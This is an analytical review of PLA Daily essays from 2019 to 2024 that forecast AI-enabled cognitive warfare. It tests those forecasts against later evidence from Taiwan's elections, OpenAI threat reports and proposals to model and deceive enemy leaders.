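# PLA Daily forecasts of AI-enabled cognitive domain operations, 2019–2024

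## The articles, their authors and how to read them as forecasts

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) is the Chinese military's broad term for actions that aim to change how an opponent perceives, thinks, feels and decides. Between 2019 and 2024, officers and military academics often wrote about these operations in PLA Daily (解放军报), the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Many predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) and brain science would make the human mind a main battlefield. They expected AI to write persuasive messages and spread them to whole populations, computer models to predict and steer the behavior of enemy leaders, and new devices or drugs to act directly on the brain.

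The predictions rest on a theory about the stages of war. PLA theorists hold that warfare passed from a mechanized stage to an informationized one, in which control of information decides the outcome, and is now moving towards intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI drives operations. Several theorists concluded that once machines do much of the fighting, the decisions humans still make will become the most valuable target. In a military journal in August 2019, Sun Wei predicted an era of "zero casualties" in which attacks shift towards the psychology of enemy decision makers, soldiers and civilians. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023) quotes the passage in *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, and leaves open whether the theorists believe that human decisions matter more than they used to or simply see new tools for influencing them.

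### The newspaper's theory page

PLA Daily runs theory essays on its Military Forum page, where the column headings include "Contending Views". The essays do not have to favor AI. In May 2020 the page carried a warning that poisoned data can mislead military AI's algorithms, that rival systems on one battlefield make each other more fragile, and that great powers may field military AI anyway because none dares to fall behind (PLA Daily, 2020). By August 2022 the page had a running column on cognitive domain operations, which included an essay on "fan wars", or clashes between online fan communities (PLA Daily, 2022).

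Most of the contributors whose positions are known teach or do research. Li Minghai wrote two widely noticed essays in early 2019. *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University and deputy director of its centre for war and crisis response. Guo Yunfei was president of the Information Engineering University, which belonged to the Strategic Support Force. This force was the PLA branch for space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare from 2015 until the leadership split it up in April 2024.

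The articles are not doctrine. The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.)*, a textbook from which senior officers study military doctrine, lists the cognitive domain beside land, sea, air, space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum, but contains little else about it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no formal definition of cognitive domain operations in any authoritative PLA text, and no public doctrine for planning and executing psychological warfare. China's defence white paper of July 2019 discusses intelligentized warfare but not cognitive domain operations.

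A signed essay therefore binds nobody, but it shows what its author wanted other officers to think, and presumably that the editors saw nothing in it the leadership would reject. The author's rank adds some weight. Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats Guo's June 2020 essay as the dominant framing within the Strategic Support Force, though not a consensus, because of the post Guo held. Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, republished the essay. Readers can easily read too much into such a text. Chinascope's *PLA: Cognitive Warfare Has Entered the Era of Combat for Brain Control*, an English translation of Guo's essay, carries an editor's note saying the essay "showed" that the PLA had already started research on human brain control. The essay shows that the idea had a senior advocate, but establishing whether a research programme existed would require evidence from budgets, patents and laboratory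 papers.

### From an American report to command of the mind

The term "cognitive domain" entered military vocabulary through the United States. In 2001 the US Department of Defense sent Congress a report on network-centric warfare, the doctrine of joining sensors, commanders and weapons in one information network. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) identifies this report as the first to add a cognitive domain to the physical and information domains. US joint doctrine of 2006 placed the minds of the decision maker and the target audience in the cognitive domain, and listed morale, unit cohesion, training and public opinion among the influences on it.

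Chinese military writers had adopted the term by 2003. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* ("Characteristics of the cognitive domain operations envisaged by the PLA"; Naganuma, 2025), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), cites a PLA Daily essay of 26 August 2003 by Chen Bingyan. Chen divided superiority in the cognitive domain into superiority of perception, knowledge, psychology and decision. The focus was still largely on the commander's picture of the battlefield, with little attention to foreign publics.

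PLA writers widened the concept because the Iranian protests of 2009 and the Arab Spring convinced them that the United States was using social media to bring down governments, and they feared that the Party could be next. The best-known expression of this fear is *Command of the Mind*, a 2014 book by Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology, which attributes the collapse of the Soviet Union to a long American manipulation of its people's beliefs. Command of the mind (制脑权) means control over an opponent's thinking, by analogy with command of the sea or the air; translators also render it as "mind superiority" or "brain control". Zeng and Shi popularised the term, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits Lu Jixuan of the Nanjing Political Institute, who published a book on cognitive domain operations in 2012, with coining it. The Japanese researcher Takahiro Tsuchiya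 also noticed the term early and, in *Neuro Security*, compared it with American talk of "mind wars".

Zeng also took the argument to PLA Daily. In an interview of 16 June 2014 Zeng named four ways to win command of the mind:

- manipulating perception through propaganda
- cutting a people off from its historical memory, so that it becomes open to new values
- changing how elites think
- taking apart the symbols that hold a national identity together

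On 17 October 2017, Zeng and Zhu Xueling defined cognitive space as "the area in which feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist". The targets they described ranged from individuals to "people around the world". They divided psychological operations into generating information, transmitting it and influencing the recipient, and wrote that attackers have the least control over the last step. They predicted that brain science would increase that control, and many later essays repeat this prediction in some form.

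Writers have never quite agreed on a definition of cognitive domain operations. In PLA Daily on 5 October 2022, Liu Shuguang described them as a contest of consciousness and thought, in peace as well as war. One side selects, shapes and delivers information to affect judgement, change perceptions and win people over, and so turn real events in its favour. The Diplomat's *China's Chilling Cognitive Warfare Plans* (2024) takes its definition from a PLA Daily piece of the same date. Other writers also include physical means used directly on the brain. Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023), in *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, describe a further extension, "social media warfare", in which platforms become a space of conflict in their own right. Naganuma finds that PLA authors use "cognitive domain" and "cognitive space" with overlapping and sometimes different meanings. This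 matters when checking predictions, because a claim that the cognitive domain will decide wars may be about what a commander sees on a sensor display or what a voter sees in a news feed.

### Eleven essays, 2019–2023

The essays in the table made predictions about cognitive operations or provided a basis for such predictions. Li Minghai's essay comes first. Beauchamp-Mustafaga dates it 15 January 2019, while The Washington Times (2019) dates it 19 January. The last column names the source for each entry.

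| Date | Author and subject | Main claim or prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2019 | Li Minghai, National Defense University, on how intelligentized wars are won | AI will be a key "war-winning mechanism" for China | The Washington Times |
| 24 December 2019 | Dong Zhiqiang, on winning in the cognitive domain | Technical progress has enlarged the cognitive space of war | Naganuma |
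| 28 January 2020 | Li Yi, on cognitive confrontation | "Brain-controlled warfare" is the trend, and the cognitive domain is the commanding height of future wars | Beauchamp-Mustafaga |
| 2 June 2020 | Guo Yunfei, president of the Information Engineering University, on command of the mind | The brain may become the main battlefield | Beauchamp-Mustafaga |
| 17 September 2020 | Dong Zhiqiang, on the path from concealment to brain control | Brain–computer interfaces and drugs that act on the nerves are possible means of control | Naganuma |
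| 10 August 2021 | Mao Weihao, on how forms of war evolve | Brain science will be hard to put to military use soon | Naganuma |
| 28 September 2021 | Li Tianxia and Li Zonghui, on the psychology of strategic decisions | Strategic confrontation increasingly takes place between commanders' minds | Beauchamp-Mustafaga |
| 4 August 2022 | Essay on "fan wars" in the cognitive operations column | Fan wars will play a pivotal role in future wars | PLA Daily |
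| 5 October 2022 | Liu Shuguang, on the basic tasks of cognitive domain operations | Selective information can turn real events in one side's favour | Naganuma |
| 13 April 2023 | Mao Weihao, on ChatGPT | Considers military uses of AI and whether it will dominate the battlefield | Naganuma |
| 18 April 2023 | Li Xiaoyang, on "intelligent communication" | AI-driven communication is an important arena of cognitive domain operations | Naganuma |

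None of the forecasts gives a probability or a year by which the change should arrive, but they vary in confidence. Li Yi described a trend already under way, Guo wrote of something that "may" happen, and Mao doubted the most dramatic technology outright.

Li Minghai repeated the prediction for a wider public in *认知域正成为未来智能化混合战争主战场* ("The cognitive domain is becoming the main battlefield of future intelligentized hybrid war"), published on the Global Times website about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Li wrote that cognitive domain operations would become the main battlefield of future war, citing mostly speeches by Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky as evidence. If a president's televised address counts as a cognitive operation, the forecast had come true long before anyone used AI in such operations.

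### How common such essays were

Essays of this kind made up a small part of the newspaper. Beauchamp-Mustafaga searched PLA Daily for "cognitive domain operations" in its several Chinese spellings and for the shorter "cognitive operations", and found no more than a dozen articles in any year from 2000 to 2020. Articles on the Three Warfares, the older PLA grouping of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare, were far more numerous at their peak in the early 2000s. The count doesn't separate proposals for Chinese action from complaints about American propaganda, and it ends before what was probably the busiest period. Naganuma cites seven PLA Daily essays from 2022, more than from any other year, and none from after April 2023.

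The best guide to the rest of 2023 and to 2024 is *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026), for which the Japanese analyst Koichiro Takagi read the newspaper's military theory essays from those two years. Takagi reports that AI appeared throughout the essays, mostly in practical roles: battlefield awareness, decision support for commanders, and unmanned weapons. Cognitive domain operations also appeared, mainly as mass persuasion. Takagi judged that the boldest ideas, intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision makers, remained "largely theoretical".

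A 2024 academic article supports the same conclusion. *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, all at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, describes a progression from stratagem to mass-media propaganda and then to "algorithmic cognitive warfare" on social platforms. The trends it lists concern ideological narratives, hybrid war, the fading line between peace and war, and the advantages that technology brings. So the vision of Guo and Li Yi was probably never typical of the theory page, and it was even less typical by 2024.

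### What the analysts did, and what they could not do

RAND's study covers the most ground. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored it, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga finished the research in December 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2022 essays appeared. Beauchamp-Mustafaga read PLA textbooks, journals, newspaper reports and patent filings, and weighed each by the author's affiliation, the place of publication, government funding and the author's record on the subject. A 2020 article on AI and psychological warfare failed this check because its author worked at a forestry university, had no earlier work in the field and acknowledged no state funding. Beauchamp-Mustafaga did not try to verify whether the technologies would work, and could not rule out secret programmes from open sources.

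Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not determine whether the ambitious writers represent mainstream PLA thought or are "outliers competing for resources". A psychological warfare specialist who tells the army that minds will decide the next war is also arguing for a larger budget. Engineers at Base 311, the PLA's only publicly known operational unit for psychological warfare, were more modest. They wrote in 2018 that the PLA had done "little research on the technology and equipment" for cognitive operations on mainstream social networks, an admission Beauchamp-Mustafaga highlighted in 2019.

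A second difficulty is that much of this literature describes what foreigners supposedly do. In 2018, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology called cognitive domain operations the main battlefield "for other countries conducting ideological penetration". This accusation is not firm evidence of Chinese plans. However, in a 2017 article on strategic psychological warfare, Liu Jifeng and two co-authors warned against foreign concepts that undermine a society from within, then immediately urged China to design and spread its own. Beauchamp-Mustafaga takes this as a sign that lists of foreign misdeeds can also serve as recommendations.

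For NIDS, Naganuma compared PLA Daily essays from July 2019 onwards with Western research and sorted their content by means, expected results, actors, targets and final aim. The resulting scheme is clear but probably neater than the essays themselves, because it combines fragments from many authors, perhaps none of whom held all of it. Naganuma then compared the scheme with one case, the false stories that circulated when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and concluded that cognitive domain operations had moved from theory into practice. Most of those who spread the stories were anonymous, so the case is better evidence of Chinese practice in general than of the PLA's.

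The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on Chinese military affairs, stays closer to individual texts, which it publishes in translation or summary. These preserve one officer's reasoning but cannot show how many other officers agree.

### Five steps and three tests

Before asking whether a forecast came true, one has to know which part of an operation it concerns. Beauchamp-Mustafaga takes a sequence of five steps from a 2016 book by Liao Dongsheng, a leading PLA specialist on psychological warfare:

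1. Collection: the attacker gathers and analyses information about the target.
2. Content creation: specialists shape a message to suit that target.
3. Transmission: the message travels by broadcast, leaflet, social network or some other channel.
4. Processing by the target: the recipient takes the message in and interprets it.
5. Feedback: the attacker observes the result, compares it with the intention and adjusts the next message.

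Western practitioners would recognise most of this. The new technologies apply to different steps. PLA writers want big data chiefly for collection and feedback, automated information processing for content, and brain imaging for feedback. Cognitive modelling, which tries to simulate how a person will interpret information and decide, belongs mainly to the fourth step, as do the proposals for direct action on the brain. Zeng and Zhu called this step the least controlled, and outsiders can hardly observe it, so the boldest forecasts concern the part of the process with the least evidence.

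PLA theorists have a standard for judging when war has changed. An essay that PLA Daily (2019) ran on 20 June 2019 treats accurate prediction as a prerequisite for preparing for war, and recalls Mao Zedong's 1938 warning that an army without accurate prediction lets war lead it in circles. According to the essay, a new form of warfare has arrived once the technology of the equipment, the organisation of the forces and the way they fight have changed, in that order. Technology is the main sign. The standard does not include results, so an army could meet all three conditions with weapons that fail to persuade anyone.

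It is fairer to check the forecasts separately for capability, use and effect. Capability is whether the technology exists and does what the writer described. Use is whether Chinese actors employ it, including the PLA, the security services and companies under contract. Effect is whether it changes minds or decisions as predicted. This is the hardest to check, because a message can reach ten million people without persuading any of them, and an enemy general may retreat for reasons unrelated to the message.

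Guo's best-known sentence, written in June 2020, is hard to test as a forecast: "the brain may become the main battlefield for future wars". "Future wars" sets no deadline, so a defender of the forecast can always say that the right war has yet to come. "May" is compatible with every outcome, whereas readers could later have assessed an estimate of, say, 70 per cent by 2035. "Main" has no stated measure and could mean the largest share of spending, the first target struck or the factor that decides who wins. "Brain" is also ambiguous, because propaganda reaches the brain too, although Guo had in mind techniques that target it directly.

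Readers can still check Guo's forecast in parts. They can ask whether, by late 2026, any device or method can alter an opponent's judgement outside a laboratory, whether a Chinese unit has fielded one, and whether anyone targeted has decided differently because of it. If all three answers were no, the forecast would be unfulfilled but not refuted.

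## AI-made messages for mass audiences

The PLA Daily forecasts about propaganda aimed at the public are the easiest to check, because the messages have to be visible to work. In the forecast process, software estimates the mood of a foreign population from online posts, produces text, voices and video to suit that mood, chooses the hour and platform, and publishes through many accounts. It then measures the response and adjusts the next batch. The newspaper's essays cover parts of this process, and the fullest version appeared in a defence technology journal.

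PLA Daily's contributors wrote mainly about the content of these messages. In their September 2021 essay on the psychology of strategic decisions, Li Tianxia and Li Zonghui wrote that AI allows sophisticated forgeries of voices, video, images, text and even handwriting, now known as deepfakes. On 17 May 2022, Lu Jie and Tan Heyi described information as a weapon that would make an enemy's people lose trust in their government, split public opinion and set social groups against each other. Citing their essay and Li Xiaoyang's April 2023 essay on "intelligent communication", Naganuma lists the material involved as text, pictures, sound, video, narratives and deepfakes.

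In June 2019, Li Bicheng, Hu Huaping and Xiong Ya urged the PLA to replace "sockpuppets" (马甲), false online identities that people run by hand, with software that would generate and adapt content by itself and choose the best time and method for coordinated posts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes the article as partly the work of Base 311 personnel, but places Li and Xiong at Huaqiao University, in Fujian near the base, which would leave only Hu in the unit. The article is only a proposal, but it is easier to check against later events than the newspaper essays because it names a practice that should disappear.

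### The starting point

Only eight months earlier, Base 311's engineers had published an article admitting how little research the PLA had done. They discussed Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE. They wrote that China needed to improve in big data, natural language processing and deep learning, and asked for better tools to synthesise voices, spread propaganda online and analyse users' feelings. To save money, they suggested working with civilian industry to buy or rent equipment, as long as this stayed secret.

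Language was another obstacle. In 2017 Lai Dongwei, a graduate student at the Nanjing Political Institute, wrote a guide to adapting messages for PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. It explained how to change mainland sentence patterns and vocabulary so that a post would sound local. Lai warned that other users would otherwise find the post "very easy to spot".

Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 items of disputed information from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August 2022, around Nancy Pelosi's visit. Ninety-one promoted the idea of unification by force, 51 attacked the government's authority and 130 targeted the morale of troops and civilians. Only 31 of the 272 appeared before China's military exercises began on 4 August. The emphasis then shifted to morale, with items on that theme rising from six before the exercises to 124 during them. According to Naganuma, differences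 between mainland Mandarin and the language people use in Taiwan exposed the operation.

Several of the fakes needed only image-editing software. One was a lobbying document altered to make it appear that a Taiwanese body had spent about US$3 million lobbying Pelosi. Another was a photograph, posted by the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate through binoculars. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found signs of compositing in it. Naganuma warned that these operations would become considerably harder to counter if generative AI let the PLA overcome the language barrier.

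### Taiwan's election of January 2024

In September 2023, researchers at RAND expected Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election to be the next target. They were right, but the prediction was fairly safe because Taiwan's government had already accused China of interfering in the November 2018 local elections.

FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a shift away from content farms, websites that turn out low-quality articles in bulk, from 2022 onwards, as platforms did more to stop coordinated false accounts. Before the 2024 vote, AI-generated or altered videos replaced written posts, while bots mainly amplified existing stories. These included a rumour from December 2021, later repackaged with AI, that the United States would hollow out Taiwan's chip industry and then abandon the island.

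Microsoft attributed some of the AI-made material in Taiwan's 2024 presidential election to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network. On election day the network posted a recording in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had already left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. The recording was probably made with AI, and YouTube removed it before it reached many people. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won the election.

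### What the operators typed

OpenAI's threat reports show how operators make their messages, because the company can read what they ask ChatGPT to do. But OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so it catches only operators who get around that restriction, and it sees little of what they do with Chinese models.

The newest of them, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts. The first probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The team used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, then posted them on X from false accounts. The team also requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and in one work report it planned repeated tests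 of topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. These activities cover most of the loop Li Bicheng and colleagues had in mind, but people still ran it.

The second group produced cartoons and comments against US tariffs and requested a design for a system to monitor public opinion. Its prompts used terms typical of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed its members. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI had an interest in publicising the case because the wider network had targeted the company with false claims that hackers had taken ChatGPT users' data. The finding of low engagement is more believable because it runs against that interest by making the threat look smaller.

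The best evidence of scale comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), which describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI traced the campaign's hashtags across several sites. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

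The user's other reports described a much larger system of "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others and thousands of accounts. The province's teams had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, but some matched material it found online, including a website it had already tied to Spamouflage. Meta had attributed that network in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

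A workforce of that size is hard to reconcile with the 2019 proposal to retire hand-run accounts. So far, AI has made the staff faster. In October 2025, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo described this as "new tools to do the same old job" (quoted in TurnTo23, *Evolution, not revolution*). OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), published that month, exposed a smaller group, probably of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT mostly for English-language posts, including some on Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea.

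OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* warns against taking too much comfort from low engagement, arguing that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of Chinese operations, which combine online manipulation with coercion offline. The February report describes operators who claimed to have spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian and filed thousands of abuse reports against another critic, Hui Bo, whose account X did restrict. The user also wrote of dissidents who had posted less or stopped altogether. If these claims are true, the effects were serious for the people concerned. But they came from intimidating individuals, whereas the PLA Daily essays on mass messaging predicted that whole populations would change their minds.

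The closest match to the automated design is a system described in documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm, which researchers at Vanderbilt University made public in 2025. According to the documents, the system collects social media data, profiles individuals and generates tailored posts for lifelike false personas. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or worked on elections. Even if the documents are accurate, a firm's account of its own product is weak evidence of how well the product works.

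### Taiwan in 2025 and 2026

In later work, before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026, Vanderbilt's researchers found AI-generated personas promoting pro-Beijing narratives, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which relays The New York Times. By then Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, had been publishing large counts for over a year. In October 2025, The Record reported that the bureau was already concerned about an attempt to shape opinion ahead of the 2026 vote. In January, Taipei Times (2026) covered the bureau's review of 2025, which described a joint effort by China's party, government, military and private companies. Republic World's *Taiwan's Top Intelligence Agency Says China Using Fake News Sites* (2026) adds that the bureau believes the Party's Central Publicity Department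 and the Ministry of Public Security directed marketing firms' work. Taipei Times (2026) also covered a further report, published in April.

The most recent account, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026), reports that Taiwan's security bureau told lawmakers China was using AI to gather polling data and candidates' policies and to shape its operations accordingly. This is the first step of the loop that PLA Daily forecast, though the claim comes from the government that the operators were targeting.

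| Period | Suspicious or fake accounts | Disputed or false items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported October 2025 | more than 10,000 | more than 1.5 million | The Record |
| All of 2025 | 45,590 | more than 2.3 million | Taipei Times; Republic World |
| Reported April 2026 | about 13,000 | 860,000 | Taipei Times |
| January to September 2026 | no figure | more than 2.5 million | Lee |

The last figure is about 48 per cent higher than the bureau's count for the same months of 2025. The account totals are less consistent, more than quadrupling between October 2025 and the full-year report, which suggests that the bureau was counting different things. The bureau also said that generative AI had produced the 860,000 messages in the April report. Nobody can reliably identify AI-written text on that scale from the text alone, so this claim is better treated as the bureau's description of the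 campaign than as a measurement.

Two investigations in late 2026 examined audience size and found far more views than the single-digit counts of the Takaichi videos. BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found more than 500 fake videos attacking the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), most of which carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Hung (2026) summarises their findings in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* ("Countdown to the local elections: BBC and The Reporter expose China's use of AI deepfakes"). The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the local elections. The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Another group of videos falsely claimed that President Lai held a US green card and would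 desert Taiwan in a war.

Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which removed them all, according to SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026) ("Tens of millions of views: the BBC finds who is behind the AI deepfakes"). The second investigation, by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, covered Threads, Meta's text-based network. Posts there from 100 suspected China-linked accounts had attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

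The BBC investigation also bears on Naganuma's warning about language. Many of the accounts claimed to be in Taiwan but mixed in simplified characters, which people in Taiwan don't use. They posted mostly during office hours, and their location data often pointed to the mainland or Hong Kong. AI tools can write convincing Taiwanese Chinese, so these mistakes were probably due to careless staff. Better-run accounts may have escaped notice.

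### Who was behind the campaigns

Some of the accounts in the BBC investigation had ties to the Chinese company Borderless, which the National Security Bureau had previously accused of cognitive warfare. As in the OpenAI cases, the evidence links the activity to a contractor or the police. Naganuma describes the same pattern in an operation exposed in 2023, in which police in the city of Yancheng, Jiangsu, and a local office of the internet regulator worked with a cybersecurity firm. The firm had earlier been a contractor for the Ministry of State Security.

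There is less public evidence of the PLA's own role. Anonymous Taiwanese officials named the Strategic Support Force as the driving force behind the 2018 interference, and the doctored frigate photograph came from a PLA command. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (DKI APCSS, 2026) quotes the US Department of War's assessment that cognitive domain operations are a key part of Beijing's pressure on Taiwan. That assessment concerns Beijing's priorities and provides little evidence of which organisation posts the material.

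Police and soldiers want different things from the same software. A provincial police unit needs to silence critics and report large numbers to its superiors. The PLA would need to weaken an enemy population's will during a crisis, in step with military operations, and a police campaign against a blogger doesn't show whether it could. But PLA writers never limited cognitive domain operations to the armed forces. In PLA Daily on 7 June 2022, Wu Jiaxi counted government bodies, news media, companies, schools and influencers among the participants. By that broad definition, the contractors' work supports the forecast, but it is not evidence that any PLA unit has adopted the tools. Outsiders would struggle to detect a competent unit using Chinese models on its own computers.

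Some of the material isn't Chinese. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that Taiwan's police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November 2026 and had passed on 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. Kuo Shih-Chieh, the deputy head of the police agency, said it was hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China because the perpetrators hid their locations. Beijing has in the past denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the bureau's October figures.

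### Output, attention and persuasion

The forecast has largely come true on capability. AI writes the posts, makes the videos and helps with the code that publishes them, and existing technology is enough for every step. Police and contractors use AI in this way, as forecast, although the fully automatic system predicted in 2019 has not replaced their staff. Use by the PLA itself is plausible but unproven.

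The evidence that the messages changed opinions is much weaker, and the large numbers add little to it. The bureau's count of 2.5 million items measures only how much China sent. The tens of millions of views are a closer measure of influence because they reflect attention, but a view may last two seconds, come from another bot or come from someone who already disliked the DPP. To show persuasion, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not.

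The election results do not settle the matter either. According to *What to Know About Taiwan's 2026 Local Election Outcomes* (Ronkin, 2026), the DPP won ten of the top city and county posts in November 2026, while the opposition Kuomintang lost three of the 14 it had won in 2022. If the campaign was meant to defeat the DPP, it evidently failed, but the party might have done better without it. Several experts who spoke to Chew doubted that the campaign aimed to elect anyone in particular and thought it was meant to spread distrust of the government and of democracy, as Lu and Tan had predicted in 2022. Such distrust builds slowly and has many domestic causes, so this version of the forecast is even harder to test.

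RAND had considered a future in which China embraces information manipulation as a leading edge of national power. Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that this would probably raise the threat to the United States only marginally, because the country could take many countermeasures. That judgement has held up well in the American cases, where the data centre and tariff campaigns of 2026 reached hardly anyone. It did not cover Taiwan, where Chinese operators share a written language with their targets and the fake videos did find an audience. In OpenAI's February report, posts from the same AI-generated batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and the popularity of the account that published them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. Operators who win over established influencers, as the Takaichi campaign claimed to have tried to do, may therefore gain more than those who switch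 to a better model.

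## Predicting and steering enemy leaders

Li Tianxia and Li Zonghui made a more ambitious forecast about the few people who decide whether a country fights and when it gives up. In their PLA Daily essay of 28 September 2021, they expected strategic confrontation to play out increasingly between commanders' minds, and they called the brain "a new high ground for military contests". (Beauchamp-Mustafaga's text dates the essay to August, but the footnote and Naganuma both give September.)

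Other PLA writers made stronger claims. Writing in *China Military Science* in 2016, Liu Yongdan and Zhang Yu claimed that data gathered in peacetime would let the PLA "accurately predict" how an enemy government and its public would view a war. Wu Mingxi, in a 2020 book on intelligentized warfare, wanted to interfere with and control enemy decision makers. Steering is harder than predicting because the attacker has to know how the target will react to something that has not happened yet.

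The idea resembles "reflexive control", a Russian method with roots in the 1930s. As Naganuma describes it, one side gives an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent freely chooses what the sender wanted. The PLA version would add a computer model of the particular opponent.

### From personal file to prediction

The process would start with personal data. Wu listed the internet, connected devices, social media, military sensors and human agents as sources on foreign leaders, and proposed a database of their contacts, finances, values, likes and dislikes. Wu was writing about tracking leaders to kill them, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out that the same files would suit tailored psychological warfare. In October 2017, researchers at Guo Yunfei's Information Engineering University drew up a similar list for cyber operations, including passwords, bank account numbers,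 keystrokes and location records.

Specialists would then turn the file into a cognitive model. In April 2018, Wang Ruifa, Luo Yuyan and Liao Dongsheng of the National University of Defense Technology defined cognitive modelling as building models of mental processes, including perception, attention, memory, learning and problem solving. Operators would give the model information and observe the simulated changes in emotion, will, attitude and behaviour. A second simulation would represent the information environment around the target. The three researchers conceded the technology could not yet give "complete insight", but they believed some mental processes follow laws a computer can reproduce. They wanted to use it mainly to improve the theory, training and evaluation of psychological warfare, a much less ambitious goal than steering a president.

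A profile might record that a defence minister is cautious and distrusts the army, but the model would have to predict what that minister will do on the third day of a blockade.

The attacker uses the prediction to choose a message or military move to suit the leader. The PLA's Academy of Military Science had already written in its 2013 textbook on strategy that deterrence should vary with the character, psychology and rationality of the other side's decision makers. In 2017 Rong Ming and Yang Jingyu of the National Defense University described a database of 20 deterrent actions, with rules of behaviour, for a deep-learning model of crises. One stage of the model represented enemy leaders taking in information and making decisions.

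Xu Chang and Gao Jinhu suggested in 2019 that the attacker could deceive the target by keeping accurate intelligence from them, staging false scenes, overloading them with information or confirming what they already expected. They also proposed releasing a falsehood in small pieces over a long period to make the target more likely to believe it.

Finally, the attacker uses the target's reaction to correct the model. Another 2019 article proposed monitoring an adversary's data for words such as "deterrence" to see quickly whether a threat had registered.

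### Orders in a familiar voice

PLA researchers proposed impersonating enemy leaders long before AI made it easy. In 2005, Ji Chengfei and two colleagues at the Xi'an Political Institute proposed publishing doctored speeches by an enemy's leaders and planting false orders in its military computers. In 2011, a team at the National University of Defense Technology suggested that the PLA imitate the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead decision-makers. Liang Xiaobo, a professor at the same university, updated the proposal in PLA Daily in 2019. Liang wrote that big data would reveal the psychology of "high-value target groups", and that software would reproduce a real person's tone, manner of speaking and emotional style so well that ordinary people would struggle to resist.

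Voice-cloning technology now exists, as the fake Terry Gou recording showed in 2024. But a commander is harder to fool than a voter, because military orders normally come through channels that check the sender. A cloned voice would be of little use unless the attacker had also broken into the network or cut the unit off from its headquarters. There is no public record of the PLA deceiving a foreign commander in this way. The technique might do more damage by making officers doubt genuine orders and lose time confirming them.

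### Signs of preparation

China has plenty of personal data to draw on. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists the thefts of personal data from the US government's personnel office and the insurer Anthem in 2015, the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and the hotel company Marriott in 2018, and the Microsoft Exchange breach of 2021. The FBI publicly attributed the Equifax theft to a PLA research institute. A 2020 leak from Shenzhen Zhenhua, a Chinese data company, suggested large-scale collection from open sources abroad as well. These cases don't prove that anyone gathered the data to predict leaders' behavior, and records such as hotel bookings are of little use for predicting whether a politician would go to war.

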